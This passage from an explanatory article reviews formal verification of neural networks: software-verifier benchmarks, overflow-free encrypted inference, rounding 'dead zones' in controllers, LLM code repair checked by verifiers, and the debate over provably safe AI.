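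The 2025 competition had the same problem. Kaulen and colleagues found that one input could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On SoundnessBench, a set of 50 properties that are all false by design, the tools NeuralSAT and CORA declared 30 properties safe between them. The strict scoring counted all 30 verdicts as correct, while the tolerant scoring counted them all as errors.

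### Verifying the program itself

One way to close the gap is to verify the code. Software verifiers, which engineers already use on industrial programs, can model every rounding step. Manino and colleagues illustrate the danger of numerical errors in code with a conversion error that destroyed a $370 million rocket.

To test how well these tools handle neural networks, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0. It contains 912 small C programs, each with one property to check; 450 are safe and 462 are not. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For some of the simplest functions, the researchers established the right answer by running the program on all of the roughly four billion possible 32-bit inputs. They built other programs so that the answer followed from the construction. The least certain answers are the 125 "safe" ones for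 networks imported from VNN-COMP, where they had to trust verifiers that reason about real numbers.

They ran eight software verifiers, in the versions from the 2024 SV-COMP, and gave each up to 900 seconds of processor time per program:

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
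| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11 per cent of the programs and incorrect ones on 3 per cent. Four of the eight tools made errors. Those from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were all false alarms, but PeSCo made the more dangerous error of declaring ten faulty programs safe. Making no errors is weak evidence of reliability for the tools at the bottom of the table, since random guessing would be right about half the time.

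Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, which C programs take from a standard library. CBMC often treated the result of such a function as an arbitrary number, so it reported violations that could not happen. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code of one such library, CBMC's errors fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But PeSCo's errors rose from 10 to 45 and CPAChecker's from 0 to 17.

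Size was the other obstacle. On average, the tools solved 42 per cent of the programs that contained a single layer of at most ten values. On the two groups of networks from VNN-COMP, which have only 64 to 512 neurons, the averages were 3 per cent and zero. The 3 per cent comes entirely from CBMC, which solved 80 of 296 programs, while the other seven tools solved none. The logic puzzles allow a fairly direct comparison with neural network verifiers, the best of which handled puzzles with up to 100 variables, while ESBMC got no further than 8.

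Manino and colleagues used ESBMC to follow progress over time, because it had the most correct answers of any tool without errors. All of them help to develop it, though they say that they made no changes to it for the study. The version from 2023 gave 436 correct verdicts and 295 incorrect ones, many of them due to a bug that nobody had noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench exposed it. Later versions went as follows:

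- **2024:** 162 correct and no errors.
- **2025:** 231 correct and ten errors, all of them faulty programs declared safe.
- **2026:** 114 correct and no errors.

The abstract describes the historical trend as "non-monotonic but constant improvements". That is fair for reliability, since the 2018 version made 83 errors, but harder to defend for the number of problems solved, since that version already had 110 correct verdicts.

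Manino and colleagues conclude that verifying neural networks at the level of code is "conceptually feasible", but that the tools cannot yet handle the scale of the problem. They plan to give software verifiers built-in support for mathematical libraries, and to adapt the linear bounds and splitting that neural network verifiers use to floating-point arithmetic.

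## What part verification should play in making AI safe

People usually run a verifier after training, to check whether a finished network has a certain property. Manino also uses verification earlier, to build components that have the property from the start.

### The equivalence paradox

In *A Tale of Two Oracles*, Manino pairs the requirements paradox with a second one, about compressed networks. Large networks contain a lot of redundancy, so engineers shrink them. Pruning removes parts of the network, quantisation stores its numbers with fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The original can serve as the oracle for the smaller copy, but engineers made the copy because the original took too much computing power to run. Checking every answer against the original would use the computing power they wanted to save, and checking only a sample can miss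 inputs on which the copy behaves differently.

Manino gives the example of a network trained on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. He lists whether the same safety properties hold at different levels of numerical precision. One property of the species setosa held with 6 and 7 bits per number, failed at every listed setting from 8 to 31 bits, and held again at the full 32, so more precision did not steadily make the network safer. He adds that behaviour may change even when accuracy does not drop.

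His answer is to produce networks that are "equivalent by design". One of his projects, CEG4N, does this for quantisation. A search algorithm looks for the fewest bits that preserve the network's answers on a set of test inputs. A verifier then tries to prove that the quantised network is equivalent to the original. If it finds an input on which they differ, CEG4N adds that input to the test set and searches again. The process can still fail if the verifier runs out of time or the search finds no suitable setting.

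Such a proof shows only that the converted copy behaves like the original to within an agreed error, so the copy keeps the original's mistakes along with its correct answers.

### Encrypted networks that cannot overflow

Manino's most developed example is private inference, in which a customer encrypts their data, a company runs a neural network on the encrypted data, and only the customer can decrypt the result. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that run under CKKS, the standard encryption scheme for this purpose.

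CKKS can add and multiply encrypted numbers and rotate their positions in an array, but it cannot compute a ReLU directly. Engineers therefore replace each ReLU with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. A very simple choice would be:

$$p(x) = 0.5x^2 + 0.5x + 0.0625$$

Between −1 and 1, this polynomial is never more than 0.0625 away from ReLU. Outside that range, the squared term makes the error grow quickly. At $x = 10$, ReLU gives 10 but the polynomial gives about 55. Feeding that 55 directly into a second unit of the same kind gives about 1,544, and a third gives about 1.2 million. Real designs use polynomials of much higher degree, which are more accurate inside their range but can grow even faster outside it. Once a number is too large for the encryption to represent, it wraps around and the decrypted output is useless. The server cannot detect this because the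 numbers stay encrypted while it processes them.

The designer therefore has to know the range of values that each activation will receive. The usual method is to run the network on a dataset and record the lowest and highest values, sometimes doubling the range for safety. Kern and colleagues show that this is not enough. They took ranges from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ran the network on USPS, another such collection. 5.18 per cent of the unmodified USPS images pushed some activation out of its range.

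Kern and colleagues also tested two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Neither network had any overflows on a fresh set of test images. But when they allowed small changes to the images, they found overflows for 46.7 per cent of the images on the larger network and 0.1 per cent on the smaller one. These figures count any value that leaves its range, even by a slight amount that may do no harm. However, when they ran a subset of the MNIST cases under encryption, every overflow led to an arithmetic error.

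Their alternative is to compute ranges that no permitted input can leave, and to build the polynomials around them:

1. The designer states which inputs are allowed, such as all images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.
2. A neural network verifier computes a guaranteed range for the input to each activation in the first layer.
3. An algorithm fits a polynomial to each activation over its range, and computes a limit $\epsilon$ on the difference between the two.
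4. The verifier moves to the next layer. Because the polynomials have introduced errors, it analyses the original network with an unknown error $\delta$ added to each earlier activation $\sigma$:

$$z = \sigma(\tilde{z}) + \delta, \quad |\delta| \le \epsilon$$

5. The third and fourth steps repeat until the last layer.

The ranges hold for every combination of errors within the limits, including the errors that the polynomials make. Adding $\delta$ also allows the use of the many existing verifiers that cannot handle high-degree polynomials, because the network in the fourth step contains only ordinary activations. Kern and colleagues prove that the finished polynomial network cannot overflow on any permitted input.

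A separate calculation bounds how far its outputs can be from the original's. Kern and colleagues follow the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. Computing a range for each network and subtracting would give a very loose bound, because it would ignore that both networks receive the same input.

They also chose networks that would be easy to convert. They trained them with a penalty on large weights, which tightens the ranges, and used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Polynomials follow a smooth curve much more closely than one with a kink. For a digit classifier with 1,024 neurons, the guaranteed limit on the output difference was 2.93 with ReLU and about 0.0003 with GELU, using polynomials of the same degree. The best results for the GELU classifiers were:

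| Task | Neurons | Original accuracy | Converted accuracy | Limit on output difference | Seconds to run encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 96 | 72.25% | 72.25% | 0.000004 | 1 |
| MNIST digits | 1,024 | 98.93% | 98.93% | 0.0003 | 39 |
| MNIST digits | 1,536 | 98.94% | 98.93% | 0.046 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,692 | 69.56% | 69.50% | 0.93 | 119 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 3,100 | 77.28% | 75.13% | 18.64 | 191 |

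The limit in the last row is too large to guarantee much about the network's answers. One class's score could fall by 18.64 while another's rises by the same amount, so an image is certain to keep its class only if the winning score leads by more than 37.28. Kern and colleagues observed scores only between −14.7 and 20.3 for this network, so no lead was that large. The proof rules out overflows, but the converted network's accuracy of 75.13 per cent is a test result. Their claim that the method works "without sacrificing predictive performance" fits the smaller networks better. With polynomials of about half the degree, the largest classifier's accuracy fell to 65.20 per cent and a run still took 167 seconds.

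The proof also leaves out the random noise that encryption adds. In tests of these classifiers, the noise changed the outputs by at most about 0.0001, and Manino lists a probabilistic treatment of it as future work. The proof also assumes that the computer finds the extremes of each polynomial correctly, although it does so with numerical methods.

The largest networks in the study have 10,300 neurons and predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Kern and colleagues expect the bounds to be loose for deeper networks, such as the best image classifiers. According to Manino's May 2026 slides, encrypted inference already extends to language models with 8 billion parameters, but without such guarantees.

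### Controllers of physical systems

An image classifier's answer does not affect the next image it receives. A controller's answer does. It sends a command to a machine, the machine moves, the sensors measure the new position, and the controller responds to that. Engineers call this a closed loop, and the properties that matter concern the whole sequence of states. Manino lists several:

- **Reachability:** the system eventually gets to a target region.
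- **Forward invariance:** a system that starts in a safe region never leaves it, like the car that must stay on the road in a cross-wind.
- **Persistence:** the system enters a region and then stays there.

Reachability and persistence also have versions in which the system must avoid a forbidden region on the way.

Nobody can check an endless sequence of states one at a time. A Lyapunov function reduces the problem to a single step. It gives each state $x$ a number $V(x)$, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a system that moves from $x$ to $g(x)$ in one step and should settle at $x^*$:

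$$V(x^*) = 0, \quad V(x) > 0 \text{ and } V(g(x)) < V(x) \text{ for every other } x$$

If the height falls at every step, the system keeps approaching the bottom of the bowl, as long as it stays in the area the proof covers. The function $V$ can itself be a neural network. The verifier then checks the last condition by splitting the area into boxes, as with the toy network. The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of measurements that describe the system. Dividing each measurement's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two measurements and a million for six.

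Manino is concerned that these proofs treat the controller's output as a continuous quantity, while real controllers use numbers with limited precision. Suppose, for example, that a controller has to bring a position $x$ to zero, and at each step it outputs a move of $-x/2$. The position halves every time, so $V(x) = x^2$ falls to a quarter of its previous value and the proof is easy. But if the motor accepts only whole numbers, the moves have to be rounded. Starting from 6.4, the rounded moves are −3, −2 and −1, which bring the position to 3.4, 1.4 and 0.4. The next move should be −0.2, but that rounds to zero, so the position stays at 0.4 forever.

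Manino calls the region where this happens the "dead zone". He proposes excluding a region around the target from the proof and showing that $V$ falls everywhere outside it when the sensor, the controller and the motor all round their numbers. In the example, the height falls whenever the position is more than 1 away from zero. The proof would then guarantee that the system gets within 1 of its target, which is weaker than the original guarantee but holds for the machine.

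This is ongoing work with the University of Birmingham, and Manino's slides give goals for it but no results. The funding comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that pays for high-risk research. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists the project as "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", led by Manino and Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham. The project has one of 15 small grants, each worth up to £500,000.

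### Language models that repair code

A verifier can also check code as a language model writes it. Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro (2024), in *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification*, tried this on programs that implement neural networks. They used a tool that makes small changes to code to turn 505 programs from NeuroCodeBench into 81,129 variants. The verifier ESBMC then checked the variants for memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array. When it found one, GPT-3.5 Turbo tried to fix the code using ESBMC's report. *A New Era in Software Security* (2025) describes a similar combination for software in general.

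Memory safety suits this method because the rules are the same for every program, so nobody has to specify what the network is for. It was also easier to check, as ESBMC found memory errors in neural network code fairly readily but had struggled to prove anything about what such networks compute. But memory safety cannot be the only test of a repair, since a program that does nothing has no memory errors. Charalambous and colleagues therefore also examined whether the model's code was relevant to the task.

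They found that the language models of the time could repair this code, but needed very specific prompts to do it acceptably. Those models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The case for having other tools find the faults and the model fix them has held up better. Dolcetti and colleagues (2026) found that models were very poor at detecting faults in generated code, but had a substantial ability to fix them when told about failed tests or possible vulnerabilities.

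### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than components. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world with a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and proving that an AI system stays within those limits. ARIA makes a similar case for its own research, arguing that testing will not be reliable enough to certify powerful AI because such AI may exploit situations that no human has experienced. ARIA also believes that people will eventually be able to build models that cover both the physical and the social conditions for human flourishing.

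In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as medicines without them are. To show that proofs about learned systems are possible, he describes a tool that extracts the algorithm from a trained network and turns it into ordinary code. In his example, the network had learned to add numbers, and a verifier proved that the extracted code adds any numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example. It also avoids the requirements paradox, since addition has a complete specification.

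The case against these plans, which Dickson (2024) sets out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, centres on the model of the world. He points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing, which also depended on the hardware and on Mars. Biology is harder still, he argues, because proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, the most advanced cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed starting data about the body, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

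One reply to Dickson is that he attacks a larger claim than the proposals make. A commenter on his post notes that the proposals' examples included DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a narrower property than never making anything harmful. If the property is that a machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list, it concerns only strings of letters, so proving it doesn't require simulating the body. But it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

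Dickson accepted that AI would probably help write proofs, and it has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But he argued that many of the greatest difficulties arise earlier, in modelling and specification, and that AI would come too late to help much with those. For example, a proof about a virus would still need an accurate model of the body.

ARIA itself has changed course. It had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme has moved £18 million into tools that help AI agents produce verified software and designs, with cybersecurity as the first application. An American military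 programme provides a precedent for this narrower aim. Its verified software components withstood sustained attack by testers, including on a helicopter.

Critics also object less to it. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to develop verified software, but argues against treating this as a substitute for work on AI safety. It also argues that restricting AI to this role, instead of building generally capable systems, would be uncompetitive.

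Manino has links to supporters of provable safety. He has an ARIA grant and is on the team list in Zeroth Research's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*. Zeroth Research is a Birmingham non-profit with about £1.17 million from ARIA, and it aims to assure the safety of AI systems "with mathematical certainty". These links don't show that Manino shares all of ARIA's beliefs or Zeroth's ambitions. According to the paper on code repair, "the next generation of AI systems requires strong safety guarantees", but Manino takes no position on catastrophic risk from advanced AI in the talks and papers discussed here.

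Manino's results on encrypted networks support the premise that ordinary testing is not enough. The larger CIFAR-10 network passed a fresh test set, then overflowed on slightly changed versions of nearly half the images. But a better kind of test found those overflows, and proof was needed only to show that none remained in the new design.

The same work supports another common argument for provable safety, that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems if they can design verifiable ones. Kern and colleagues did this by choosing GELU and penalising large weights. But their largest classifier lost accuracy, and its output bound was too loose to guarantee its answers, which gives some weight to the worry about competitiveness.

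The encrypted networks provide no evidence about modelling the physical world, because the original network, the polynomials and the set of permitted inputs are all mathematical objects. The work on controllers, however, depends on a physical model. Engineers have good equations for many machines and can measure how far reality departs from them. Dickson's examples from biology therefore do not show that such proofs are useless, but they do mean that each guarantee lasts only while its assumptions hold. For this reason, Ammann's thesis includes monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs. Such a monitor could detect a gust stronger than the car's proof allows, but perhaps too late to keep the car on the road.

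Even if the physics were modelled perfectly, the dead zone would remain a difficulty, because a proof that leaves out the controller's rounding can fail. Engineers can at least model that rounding exactly. The specification is a harder problem, and Ammann and Manino largely agree on this. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Her programme also covers the question of whose preferences should decide which risks are acceptable, which a verifier cannot answer.
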